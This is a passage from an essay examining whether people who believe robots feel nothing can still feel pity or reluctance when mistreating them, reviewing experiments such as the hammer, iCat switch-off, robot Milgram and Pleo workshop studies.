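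Sweeney also thinks parents can discourage this sort of behaviour without a law. She compares it with teaching a child to destroy teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies, which is legal but poor parenting. This is a fair point against legislation, but it doesn't address Levy's worry about the child.

### Whom does "we" cover?

Sweeney's account of what "we" believe about robots fits a large group of adults fairly well. The objection applies most clearly to people who are sure that a robot feels nothing. They make up at least 45% of adults in the American figures, and probably considerably more for an ordinary robot toy.

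People who are unsure whether robots feel anything are a separate case. A hunter who fires into a moving bush without checking whether someone is behind it doesn't believe he is shooting at a person, but he is practising indifference to the possibility. Someone who kicks a robot that he thinks might feel pain is in a similar position. Unlike a man who kicks a dog, he isn't disregarding pain he believes is real, but he can't claim that there was nothing to disregard.

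The similarity between the two cases depends on how likely the owner thinks it is that the robot dog feels pain. The invented numerical example counted belief in sentience as either 1 or 0, but it could use the owner's confidence instead. With belief weighted at 0.8, kicking the robot dog had 11% of the effect of kicking the real dog if the owner was certain that the robot felt nothing. This would rise to only 15% if he thought there was a 5% chance that it could feel, but to 54% if he thought there was a 50% chance. An owner could answer "not sure" at either 5% or 50%, and the objection is much stronger at 5%.

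Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they would give it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%. By that standard, someone who thinks a robot is as likely as not to have subjective experience would owe it nothing yet. But the question was about what people owe a machine, whereas Kant's concern was what mistreating it does to the person. A man may sincerely think he owes a robot nothing and still get used to ignoring what he suspects is pain, so the survey answer doesn't show that unsure people can mistreat robots as harmlessly as convinced disbelievers can.

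People who attribute feelings to a robot can't use the objection as a defence, but they may still care less about the robot than about a dog. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about protecting AI systems with subjective experience, support was much lower than for protecting animals and closer to that for protecting businesses. So believing that a machine has experiences doesn't by itself lead people to value its welfare as much as an animal's.

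An objector could reply that people who think robots suffer are the least likely to hit them, so people who are sure that robots feel nothing will do most of the hitting. This is plausible for adults, though the children in the Japanese mall are a partial exception. The objection would then be strong for most adults who mistreat robots, but much weaker for young children, or for dementia patients who believe a robot like Paro is alive. If cruelty to animals does make people crueller to one another, there could still be a case for discouraging rough treatment of lifelike robots in nurseries and care homes, even if the objection is right about everyone else.

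## Do people react morally to robots they take to feel nothing?

Flattery's reply to the belief objection depends on there being people who pity a robot even though they are sure it feels nothing. Showing that people in general feel sorry for robots isn't enough, because the ones who feel sorry might be the ones who suspect that the robot can suffer. Flattery cites several experiments and a few public incidents, and says that the people involved "almost certainly" believed the robots were not sentient. This may well be true, but it is an inference that researchers have seldom checked.

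### Hammers, switches and electric shocks

Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007), in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, gave 25 design students in the Netherlands a hammer and told them to kill a cheap crawling robot with two light sensors. Each student first spent three minutes leading the robot around with a flashlight. It followed the beam well for 14 students but wandered for the other 11, because the researchers had turned one sensor down. An experimenter then told each student that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence and that they must kill it at once to stop it passing on its genes. On average, students struck the wandering robot 9.6 times and the capable one 3.4 times. Many seemed to feel bad. One called the robot innocent, and another protested, "This is inhumane!"

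Flattery takes this experiment and a companion study to show that people resist striking or switching off robots that simulate intelligence and emotion. But the crawling robot simulated no emotion, and the students destroyed every one they were given. The number of blows is also a poor measure of reluctance. A student who felt sorry for the robot might finish it with one hard blow, or start gently and need several. Bartneck and colleagues saw both on video. They had planned to time each student's hesitation before the first blow, but the camera did not record the sound they needed.

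The students may also have gone easier on the capable robot because it looked more expensive. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledge that people would sooner smash a Nestlé egg than a Fabergé egg, but they answer that anyone about to kill a living thing would worry about taking a life before worrying about the cost. This answer works only if the students thought the robot was in some way alive, which the researchers had not measured. Still, the robot's apparent price is a poor explanation for why someone would call it innocent.

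The companion study, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), directly measured people's hesitation to switch off a robot. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the iCat, a robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. The iCat made either clever or poor suggestions, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy. Participants had read beforehand that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When they were told to do so, the iCat began pleading to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. All 38 participants with usable results switched it off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been clever and agreeable, but only 11.8 seconds if its suggestions had been poor and its manner pushy.

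This is better evidence because the robot behaved as if it wanted something and nobody stood over the participants. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes a scientist who watched participants and forced them to comply, but according to Bartneck and colleagues, the experimenter had left the room and participants were free to leave the robot on. Participants may still have delayed for other reasons, such as politeness toward a pleasant partner who was still speaking or reluctance to delete something they couldn't get back.

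Obedience played a larger part in a third experiment. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) repeated Stanley Milgram's study, in which an experimenter told people to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks, but used a robot as the learner. The robot shook its arms and complained that the shocks were hurting it. All 20 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's study that the experiment copied, which had a human learner. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but the experimenter's urging always got them to continue.

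Obedience explains why these people continued, but it doesn't explain their compassion. *Flattery* claims that people are reluctant to hurt robots, not that this reluctance usually stops them, so full compliance doesn't refute it. But the compliance does suggest that the reluctance was weak, since a few words from a stranger overcame it every time.

The wording of the hammer experiment is a further difficulty, because the experimenters told students to "kill" the robot and spoke of its genes, which invited the students to treat it as a living thing. Nearly all the students who can be heard on the surviving recordings giggled or laughed towards the end. Bartneck and Hu compare this with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants, who thought they were hurting someone. But people also laugh when a researcher asks them to do something absurd.

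### Films, stories and physical responses

Other researchers measured empathy rather than behaviour. In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots* (2009), Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues compared responses to robots that looked human to different degrees. According to Flattery, viewers who watched someone treat a robot harshly empathised more if it looked humanlike than if it looked like a machine. In *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared a physical robot with a simulated one. Flattery reports that people tended to empathise more with the physical robot, which acted as though it feared losing its memory.

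The comparison by Seo and colleagues supports Flattery more than the one by Riek and colleagues does. Someone might reasonably, if mistakenly, think that a robot with a human face is more likely to have feelings than a vacuum cleaner, so belief could explain the difference Riek and colleagues found. It is much harder to see why anyone would think a robot is more likely to feel fear because it is on the table rather than on a screen. If the physical robot still gets more sympathy, something other than considered belief is probably responsible.

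Flattery also cites a 2015 experiment in which Darling, Nandy and Breazeal had people hit small insect-like robots called Hexbug Nanos. People showed more empathy when the researchers had described a robot as having a mental life and its own emotional profile. This is weak evidence for a claim that belief matters little. The description might have only engaged people's imagination, but it might also have made them less sure that the robot had no emotions.

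Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues added bodily measures and brain scans. Across two experiments, described in Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, they showed films of someone tormenting or cuddling a small green robot, a person dressed in green or a green box. Forty volunteers watched the films of the robot, which made crying and choking noises when someone hurt it and purred when someone was kind. They had a definite emotional response to its treatment. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) review such work in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* and report that seeing someone abuse a robot produces patterns of brain activity like those for a human victim, but considerably weaker.

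These measures address one worry about questionnaires, that participants may claim to feel sorry for a robot because saying so sounds kind. But they can't show what a viewer believes. A scan of someone who thinks the robot is suffering might look much like a scan of someone who knows it isn't but is upset by the noise.

### A robot dinosaur, a robot dog and a hitchhiker

The most quoted evidence comes from a conference workshop in Geneva. Darling (2021), in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, describes how she and Hannes Gassert gave about 30 people five Pleos, which are robot baby dinosaurs. The participants formed groups, named their robots and dressed them for a fashion show. After 45 minutes and a coffee break, the organisers announced that the Pleos had been naughty and needed corporal punishment. A few people tapped their robots on the back. One woman took out her Pleo's batteries and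 sheepishly explained that she wanted to spare it the pain. When the organisers uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet, everyone refused to use them.

Flattery's account ends there, but Darling describes what happened next. The organisers told participants they could save their own group's robot by hitting another group's with a hammer. One woman agreed, but she stopped in mid-swing, bent down to pet the dinosaur and gave up. Finally, the organisers threatened to destroy all five robots unless someone sacrificed one, and a man struck his own group's Pleo with a hatchet while others covered their eyes.

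In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that the Pleo was an unfeeling machine, and most people thought legal protection for robots would be ridiculous. Yet the same people had been strongly reluctant to hit the robots. The usual alternative explanations are weaker here than in the laboratory. The organisers had said that damage didn't matter, which makes the robots' price less relevant, and obedience would have led people to hit the robots sooner.

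There are still reasons for caution, and Darling herself says the workshop "wasn't science". The participants gave their opinions in front of one another, and it would have been embarrassing to admit believing that the robot dinosaurs had feelings. They had also spent most of an hour playing a game in which the robots were pets, and may have just kept playing. People might also refuse to smash a mascot they had just named and dressed, even if it had no moving parts.

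An earlier incident avoids some of these problems. Darling had urged a friend to hold her own Pleo up by the tail so he could see what its tilt sensor would do. When it squirmed and whimpered, she began to panic, told him to put it down, and stroked it to make it feel better. She knew exactly what the robot's program would do, and her behaviour embarrassed her. This is only one person's recollection, but it is hard to argue that she secretly thought the Pleo was in pain.

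The public incidents involve far more people, but much less is known about those people. In February 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of its doglike robot Spot, in which an employee kicks the robot and its legs scramble to keep it upright. Many viewers objected, and CNN asked whether it was cruel to kick a robot dog. Flattery writes that "no one doubted" that Spot was incapable of suffering. The viewers clearly knew that Spot was a robot, since they said that kicking even a robot dog seemed wrong. But many adults in the Sentience Institute's survey were unsure whether any machine is sentient, so some of Spot's defenders may have been unsure about Spot. Their comments also don't show how many other viewers felt nothing when they watched the kick.

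Later in 2015 someone dismembered hitchBOT, a simple robot that relied on strangers to carry it across several countries. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* (2025), a review in a psychology journal, says the news stunned the world. Flattery's theory is that people respond to behaviour that looks sentient. HitchBOT's case fits this theory less well than Spot's does, because most of the mourners were responding to a report that vandals had wrecked a friendly experiment in trust. People would probably also be upset if someone burned down a little free library. The soldiers Flattery mentions, who wanted their own damaged robots repaired and not replaced, are weak support for the theory too, since a person can feel the same way about a watch.

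Watching someone mistreat a robot is also different from mistreating one. According to the Indirect Robots Argument, people who mistreat robots become harder by suppressing their own pity or reluctance. Spot's defenders weren't suppressing anything, and much of what they felt was anger at the man kicking the robot. Their reaction shows that seeing robot abuse upsets many people, but it doesn't show that the employee who kicked Spot felt any pity or reluctance himself. The iCat and Pleo participants, however, do seem to have felt some.

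### What viewers of abuse videos say

In more recent research, participants give their reasons in their own words. Yang and colleagues showed each of 201 online participants one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a six-legged spider robot. In the others, people kick and shove either a simple two-legged robot or a humanoid made by the company Unitree. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same videos and a sample of the same size, with the same average age and numbers of men and women. The two papers almost certainly report on the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent results.

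Average ratings of anger were 4.2 for the two-legged robot and 4.1 for the humanoid, but only 3.0 for the spider. Guilt showed a similar but weaker pattern. Yang and colleagues state that both of the more humanlike robots caused significantly more guilt than the spider, but by their own figures the difference between the humanoid and the spider falls short of the usual threshold for significance. They also used webcams and software to detect angry expressions. These appeared mainly in people who watched the two-legged robot and hardly ever in those who watched the humanoid, even though both groups said they were about equally angry. Either the software missed many angry expressions or people can be angry without showing it on their faces.

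These ratings count against one rival explanation. If viewers mainly disliked the destruction of property, the spider video should have angered them most, because the spider lost its legs while the other robots mostly stumbled and fell. Some viewers of the spider video did complain of waste, but they were less angry on average than people who watched a robot being pushed about. (The humanoid may have looked more expensive, which would weaken this point a little.)

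The written answers come closest to the evidence Flattery needs, because some viewers state outright both their disbelief and the feeling it was supposed to prevent. One viewer wrote that the spider robot "has no feelings" but that the video was still a bit saddening. Another called the treatment morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it". A third, who had seen one of the more humanlike robots, wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings."

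Other viewers of the spider video reasoned as an objector would expect. They said that the robot couldn't feel pain, so breaking its legs was no big deal, and one reported that nothing at all had gone through their mind. Their disbelief may have kept them calm, or they may have felt nothing and then offered the most obvious justification. The papers don't give counts for each kind of answer, so we can't tell from them which was more common.

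When the robot was more humanlike, viewers wrote more about the people in the video. They called the behaviour bullying, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Many still said that the robot had no feelings, but this no longer answered their complaint, which was about the bully rather than any harm to the robot. Some took the abuse as a sign of bad character, while others feared that it would lead to worse. Only the second group was making Kant's claim about hardening, and their comments were opinions about human psychology rather than evidence that the claim is true.

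The robots' appearance may not be the only cause of this change. In the two videos of humanlike robots, people laugh as they kick and push, whereas the person dismantling the spider removes its legs one at a time, which several viewers took for a test of how the robot would cope. Viewers might well condemn the laughing group and excuse the person who seemed to be running a test even if the robot were the same. The 2025 paper describes the Unitree robot as a humanoid in one place and as a four-legged, animal-like machine in another. The 2026 paper identifies it as the G1, a humanoid.

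### Did anyone ask what the participants believed?

Bartneck and his colleagues based their experiments on the assumption that people who consider a robot a machine should have no trouble destroying it or switching it off with its owner's permission. They reasoned that people who hesitate must therefore consider it to some extent alive. Bartneck later told Popular Science that people perceive robots as "somewhat alive". The assumption is very close to the second step of the belief objection, that beliefs about sentience govern moral reactions, but Bartneck used it to infer people's beliefs from their reactions.

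Flattery rejects this reasoning, citing Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) and Coghlan and colleagues (2019), who also warn against inferring belief from empathy. The warning is sound, but it limits what Flattery can conclude. If we can't infer belief from hesitation, we can't infer disbelief from it either. We would expect the iCat results if participants hesitated despite being certain that the robot felt nothing, but also if only those who weren't certain hesitated.

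We can't tell these possibilities apart from the averages. Only eight people had the clever, agreeable iCat, and their times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 seconds. If five of them took 18 seconds each and the other three took 62, the average would be exactly 34.5 seconds, with almost the same spread as the real results. Three people who half believed the robot's pleas could therefore account for most of the extra delay. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask participants what they believed, then look separately at those who were sure the robot felt nothing.

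Few of them asked, as this summary of the studies with enough published detail shows:

| Study | People | Question about the robot's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, hammer | 25 | None reported |
| Bartneck and colleagues, iCat | 38 | None reported |
| Bartneck and Hu, electric shocks | 20 | None reported |
| Darling, Pleo workshop | About 30 | Group discussion afterwards |
| Yang and colleagues, abuse videos | 201 | None reported, but some viewers raised it |
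| Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017), in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* | 80 | Survey question about emotion |

The hammer paper said the iCat study would include a questionnaire on whether the robot seemed alive, but the iCat paper gives no results from one.

Carlson and colleagues did ask about the robot's emotional capability, and the results pose a problem for Flattery. Small groups worked on a survival exercise while either a Nao robot or a computer with a similar face recorded their choices. The machine got two answers wrong and apologised. An actor posing as a participant then either responded neutrally or insulted it. People who heard him insult the robot felt mild sympathy for it, but more than people felt for the insulted computer. They also rated the robot's emotional capability slightly above the middle of the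 scale, and higher than people who saw him treat it neutrally did. The robot followed the same script in both cases, so the insults alone seem to have raised the rating.

The people who sympathised most were apparently not disbelievers. But one survey item asked whether the robot had as much emotion as a human, and few adults would probably believe this of a Nao that had just misheard them twice. They may have been rating how emotional it seemed, or they may have felt sorry for it first and adjusted their answer to match. Either way, the result suggests that people who dismiss robot feelings in general may answer differently straight after watching someone mistreat a robot.

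Darling recounts a small experiment in which the hosts of the radio programme *Radiolab* asked six children, aged about seven or eight, to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down. A Furby is a furry talking toy that says it is scared in that position. The children put the hamster down after about eight seconds and the Furby after about a minute, but held the doll until their arms got tired. When the hosts asked whether the Furby felt fear as they did, some said yes, some said no and some weren't sure. Their reluctance to keep holding it upside down is therefore poor evidence of how people treat robots they believe feel nothing, though adults who are sure a Furby feels nothing report the same discomfort.

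Other evidence suggests that people's compassion for a robot doesn't depend only on what they think about its mind. Kuster, in *I saw it on YouTube*, studied 160 people's responses to online videos of Boston Dynamics robots and of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. A robot's surprisingly human abilities seemed to do more than its appearance to make people attribute a mind to it, but its appearance may have done more to attract compassion and protectiveness. If so, people can feel most protective of one robot while attributing more of a mind to another. However, "mind" here includes abilities such as planning, so the result bears only indirectly on beliefs about pain.

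Design students almost certainly believed a crawling gadget that follows a flashlight felt nothing, and Darling almost certainly believed the same of her Pleo. This is less certain for the iCat's partners, who had just heard it plead, and less certain still for everyone who saw Spot on the internet. Even so, the Pleo discussion and the written comments on the abuse videos make it very likely that some people feel pity or reluctance on behalf of a robot they believe feels nothing. Any version of the objection that depends on disbelief always preventing these reactions is therefore wrong.

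Flattery also claims that moral reactions are less sensitive to belief than to behaviour. These experiments offer much less support for that claim. Most of them varied how the robot looked or acted without measuring belief, so they can show that behaviour affects moral reactions, but not that it affects them more than belief does.

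## Does changing what people believe about a robot's feelings change how they treat it?

The belief objection makes a testable prediction. Suppose two groups watch the same robot dog limp across a floor. Researchers convince one group that the dog feels pain and the other that it doesn't, then ask everyone to kick it. If explicit belief governs moral reactions, the second group should be much less reluctant. If people respond mainly to behaviour, as Flattery argues, the groups should differ little, because both saw the same limp.

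Researchers have mostly used written stories and pictures instead of limping robots. What they say to change people's beliefs about a robot's feelings may also engage their imagination, as the descriptions in Darling's Hexbug experiment may have. Some experiments measure moral judgments, others measure reported feelings, and a few record what people do. The objection concerns moral reactions and habits, so moral judgments on a questionnaire are the least direct evidence for or against it.

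### Judging harm to a robot that can feel

Sari Nijssen and colleagues gave people moral dilemmas in which they could sacrifice a robot to save anonymous humans. Radboud University's summary, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), reports that participants were less likely to sacrifice the robot when the researchers presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. LMU Munich's summary, *Robot saved, people take the hit*, reports that some people were willing to endanger human lives out of concern for a robot.

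An objector would expect this result, since participants' choices differed with their beliefs about the robot's mind. But the description gave the robot thoughts and experiences as well as pain, so participants may have spared it because they had got to know it as an individual. The emergency was also imaginary, so their choices had no real consequences. And sacrificing a robot to save people isn't cruel, just as it wouldn't be cruel to let a much-loved dog die to save five strangers.

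Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, asked about cruelty directly. In two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, people read about George, a social robot capable of several thousand movements. Half read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and half that he had no emotional abilities. They then read about a Dr Richardson, who either regularly oiled George's circuits or regularly stabbed a scalpel into his sensors. Participants rated how far they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average ratings were as follows:

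| | Emotional George | Unemotional George |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, stabbed | 2.95 | 2.09 |
| Experiment 1, oiled | 2.61 | 1.84 |
| Experiment 2, stabbed | 2.73 | 1.57 |
| Experiment 2, oiled | 2.14 | 1.34 |

The description changed people's beliefs about George's pain but had no clear effect on their moral judgments. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), they rated the stabbing 2.33 on average in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and the oiling a little over 5 in both. They rated the stabbing slightly worse when George was described as emotional, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance both times. The effect may be real, since it went in the same direction in both experiments, but if so it is tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

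People who were nearly certain that George felt nothing still thought it was wrong to stab him. This counts against the idea that beliefs about sentience govern moral judgments, but the evidence is limited. Even the people who read about an emotional George mostly disagreed that he could feel pain, so the experiments only compared strong disbelief with weaker disbelief. They can't show how people would judge the stabbing if they were convinced that it hurt him.

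Participants may also have been objecting to something other than harm to George. In the first experiment, Dr Richardson stabbed George out of envy of the robot's creator, so they may have been condemning his motive or the damage to another man's work. In the second, Dr Richardson was the creator and was bored with keeping George running. People still condemned him, although a little less, so damage to someone else's work can't be the whole explanation.

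The result also fits poorly with Flattery. An emotional George behaves much more like a sentient being than an unemotional one, so if people respond to sentient-like behaviour, stabbing him should have seemed clearly worse. However, reading that a robot shows fear may have less effect than seeing it. Participants may also have judged Dr Richardson mainly by his intentions. They rated him as much less kind and helpful in general if he stabbed George, whether or not George was emotional.

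### One face with two labels

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) measured feelings rather than judgments in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*. The title is their term for a tendency to deny robots humanlike capacities because robots aren't biological. In their first two studies, with 204 and 301 participants, some people saw a photograph of a person and read that it showed a human. Others saw the same photograph but read that it showed an advanced humanoid robot, and a third group saw a picture of an existing robot. All scores run from 0 to 10.

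| | Human, called human | Human, called robot | Existing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort interacting with it (study 1) | 7.01 | 5.67 | 4.30 |
| Comfort shopping where it works (study 2) | 9.11 | 5.35 | 3.92 |
| Seems to have consciousness and a soul (study 2) | 8.60 | 1.68 | 0.90 |

Unlike the studies of pity for robots, this design allows a comparison between the effects of belief and appearance. In the first study, the two effects were about equal. Calling the pictured human a robot lowered comfort by 1.34 points, and showing an existing robot instead lowered it by a further 1.37. In the second study, the label lowered comfort by 3.76 points and the change of picture lowered it by 1.43. Anyone who holds that considered beliefs have little effect on people's feelings towards robots has to explain why the label had the larger effect in the second study.

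Flattery could reply that this is the wrong feeling to measure. A customer may be uneasy about a robot pharmacist because she doubts it will notice a mistake in her prescription, but still be horrified to see someone beat it. The label also changed more than beliefs about sentience. People learned from it that what they saw had been made in a factory and built to pass for human, and either fact might unsettle them. The existing robots already looked fairly human, so appearance could make less difference. Flattery's theory is also mainly about behaviour, which a photograph doesn't show.

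In their third study, De Freitas and colleagues told people that the robot was "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way" and could pass as human in long conversations. Participants still gave it only 1.72 out of 10 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for the same woman described as human. They gave the supposed human only 7.62 for being a living organism, so some of them may have suspected a trick or answered carelessly. Danaher argued that a robot that behaved just like a sentient animal would give people the same grounds for believing it has feelings, but these participants apparently didn't reason that way. Sweeney limits people's disbelief to present circumstances, but if most people are like these participants, it could continue with future robots.

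In the fifth study, some participants evaluated a shop employee they believed was human, then learned that the employee was a robot and answered the same questions again. Their second evaluation averaged 5.53, almost the same as the 5.67 from people who had known from the start, while people who thought they were evaluating a human gave 6.44. The picture had not changed, so the lower ratings must have come from what participants now believed, or from annoyance at having been misled. But when participants knew from the start, the 35% who had scored lowest on a questionnaire about favouring humans over robots rated the robot and the human about the same.

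None of these labels separates the belief that something is a robot from the belief that it has no mind. The fourth study comes closer. Two hundred people watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, then wrote down why the argument was probably true. Everyone then saw the same picture of Erica, an existing humanoid robot. When asked whether robots could eventually have conscious minds, people who had watched the first video averaged 6.36 out of 10, compared with 3.02 for the others. They were also more comfortable with the thought of shopping in a store with such a robot (5.11 compared with 3.88) and more interested in the robot as a companion.

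This is good evidence that beliefs about robot minds affect feelings towards robots, although the videos changed comfort by little more than a third as much as they changed belief. Participants had also just spent several minutes arguing for one side, and may have tried to keep their later answers consistent with it. The belief was about what robots might eventually have, so it isn't clear that anyone thought Erica herself was conscious. De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask how people would feel if someone hurt her.

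### What people did

The same study included one decision with real consequences. Each participant chose which of two organisations would receive a dollar from the researchers. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots was chosen by 50% of those who had watched the video in favour of robot minds and 40% of those who had watched the other video. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with about 100 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether the videos affected the choice. It would have needed nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points.

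The donation wouldn't have been a good measure of kindness even with a larger sample. Participants read that the society, despite its name, worked to advance the development of humanlike robots, and that the alternative, the Center for the Study of Existential Risk, worked to prevent it. Someone who thought robots could suffer might have chosen the center to keep suffering robots from existing. Participants also weren't donating their own money.

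In another of Nijssen's studies, children could share their stickers with a robot. Sharing meant giving something up, so the study tests conduct better than an imaginary dilemma does. *A 'sweet' robot?*, an IO+ article about her research, reports that children shared more willingly if they thought the robot was displaying human behaviour, whatever it looked like. Nijssen says people want to protect a robot when they perceive it as having feelings. But a child may think a robot is acting like a person without believing that it feels anything, so the result fits Flattery's view at least as well as the objector's.

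The most dramatic evidence about how people treat robots comes from a robot version of Milgram's electric shock experiment. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) followed the version of Milgram's experiment in which the learner was close to the person giving the shocks. They told participants that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Participants had to raise the shock by 15 volts each time the robot made a mistake. The robot begged them to stop and said, "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times.

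Bartneck and Hu also compare the robot with a computer-generated learner in a virtual environment, which Mel Slater and colleagues used in 2006.

| Learner | Gave the highest shock | Average final shock |
|---|---|---|
| Human (Milgram) | 40% | 315 volts |
| Virtual character (Slater and colleagues) | 17 of 20 | Not given |
| Robot (Bartneck and colleagues) | 20 of 20 | 450 volts |

The gap between the human and the robot is very large, but three people account for the gap between the robot and the virtual character. Bartneck and Hu mention that those who stopped early may have known about Milgram's experiment.

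The people who shocked the robot showed compassion for it, but Bartneck and colleagues describe nothing like the severe distress some of Milgram's participants felt afterwards. *Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020) quotes reports of one man who checked the death notices in a newspaper for fear that he had killed the learner, and another who was shaking so much that he wasn't sure he could drive home.

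No learner suffered in any of these experiments. Milgram's learner was an actor who received no shocks, so the man who read the death notices was distressed by his belief that he had done serious harm. He resembles the man in the earlier example who kicks a robot he mistakes for a stray dog. Birhane and van Dijk use the case to distinguish the world as a participant perceives it from the world as an outside observer does. They conclude that a robot can't be the victim of unjust treatment, but that the person who mistreats it, or society at large, might be. An objector can agree and add that a person who knows he is only shocking a machine isn't at risk of becoming like Milgram's participants, because he doesn't perceive himself as hurting anyone.

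The gap between 40% and 100% can't be credited to belief alone, because the two learners differed in much more than what participants believed about them. One was a man with a human voice and the other a machine with a synthesised one. Flattery predicts that people would be more reluctant to shock the man even if belief had no influence, since his behaviour was far more human. The robot study also used Dutch university students and employees, while Milgram's participants were Americans tested decades earlier. A fairer test would keep Milgram's actor and tell half the participants that he was acting. If those participants calmly went on to 450 volts while he screamed, that would show that belief has a strong effect, but if they still sweated and hesitated, the result would favour Flattery's account.

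Whether people give shocks under orders is a crude measure of how their beliefs affect their behavior. Two-fifths of Milgram's participants gave the highest shock to someone who seemed to be in agony, so believing the pain was real often didn't stop them. In the robot experiment, everyone gave the highest shock, so the results couldn't have shown any difference between participants who suspected that the robot felt something and those who were sure it didn't. Bartneck and Hu acknowledge that people might have given stronger shocks if the controls had allowed it.

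### When treatment changes belief

How people treat a robot can also change what they believe about its feelings. The objection doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that people's beliefs are already settled.

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, found in four experiments that people attributed more mind to a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse after learning that someone had intentionally harmed them. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, readers attributed more mind to a vegetative patient whose nurse deliberately unplugged the food supply than to one whose nurse did her job. But in a fifth experiment, people attributed less mind to plainly conscious victims after learning that someone had victimised them.

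Ward and colleagues explain the first result by suggesting that a wrong seems to people to need a victim who suffers, so when people see what looks like a cruel act, they perceive someone as suffering even if no one is. This may help explain why, in the experiment by Carlson and colleagues, people who heard an actor insult a Nao robot rated the robot as more emotional than people who saw him treat it neutrally.

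Wieringa and colleagues took their story about George and Dr Richardson from this research, and their pain ratings show a smaller version of the same effect. Reading that George was stabbed raised people's ratings of his capacity for pain by between 0.2 and 0.6 points, even if they had also read that he had no emotional abilities. But it didn't raise their ratings of his mind as a whole, which also covered abilities such as planning and feelings such as fear. Two opposite tendencies seem to have cancelled out. People who thought George could feel more pain also rated his mind higher overall, but among people who rated his pain equally, those who had read about the stabbing rated his mind lower. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that readers may first have reacted to the cruelty and then reasoned their reaction away, though they say their data can't establish the cause.

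Seeing someone stab a robot may make people slightly less sure that it feels nothing. In the second experiment, stabbing the unemotional George raised his average rating from 1.34 to 1.57, still very close to "strongly disagree". This could weaken people's disbelief just when it is meant to keep them calm, but the shift is far too small to turn many disbelievers into believers.

Kindness can have a similar effect. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. Some imagined repairing it, others imagined moving it to the next room, and the rest imagined watching the relative do one or the other. People who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it, and they were more reluctant to throw it away. Imagining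 the relative repairing it had no such effect. But imagining the repair themselves made no significant difference to people's reluctance to hit the robot with a bat, the response most relevant to an argument about cruelty.

The last of the *Anti-Robot Speciesism* studies examined how people view robots when humans use them in a way that destroys them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 519 people to imagine robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and showed them a video of one introducing itself. About a third read nothing more. Others read either that the robots died when their parts eventually wore out, or that people sent them to work in radioactive mines, where radiation killed them early. Participants then rated the robots' capacity to understand harm and their own moral concern for the robots, both from 0 to 100.

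| Description | Capacity to understand harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 47 | 51 |
| Wear out naturally | 49 | 49 |
| Die in radioactive mines | 40 | 35 |

The moral concern score combined four statements, such as that it would be wrong to cause the robot avoidable harm. A score of 51 means that people on average neither agreed nor disagreed, although they had just read that the robot's mind was indistinguishable from a human's. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show exactly how much less concern people had for the robots than for humans, but few people would be so undecided about harming a person. One possible reason, based on the capacity score, is that participants didn't accept that a robot which seemed mentally identical to a human would understand harm as a human does.

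De Freitas and colleagues think people lowered their opinion of the mining robots' minds to avoid feeling uncomfortable about using them, as some research suggests meat eaters do with animals. If so, people sometimes disbelieve in a robot's suffering because they want to use it. The figures support this explanation only modestly. By the researchers' own analysis, the lower opinion of the robots' minds accounted for about a quarter of the fall in concern from 51 to 35, and about a third of the fall from 49 to 35. Participants may have had a better reason for the rest, since people might have to go into a radioactive mine if robots don't. They also had little reason to feel uncomfortable, because they weren't using the robots themselves.

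If De Freitas and colleagues are even partly right, an objector can't assume that disbelief in robots' feelings always protects a person's character. Imagine a manager who works lifelike robots until they break and tells himself that they don't mind. He is correct about today's robots. But if he believes it because it is convenient, he may be practising a way of thinking that would be just as convenient with underpaid labourers. Nobody knows whether people pick up such a habit from robots, because each participant in the mining study read a single description and answered once.

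## How can someone feel for a thing they believe cannot feel?

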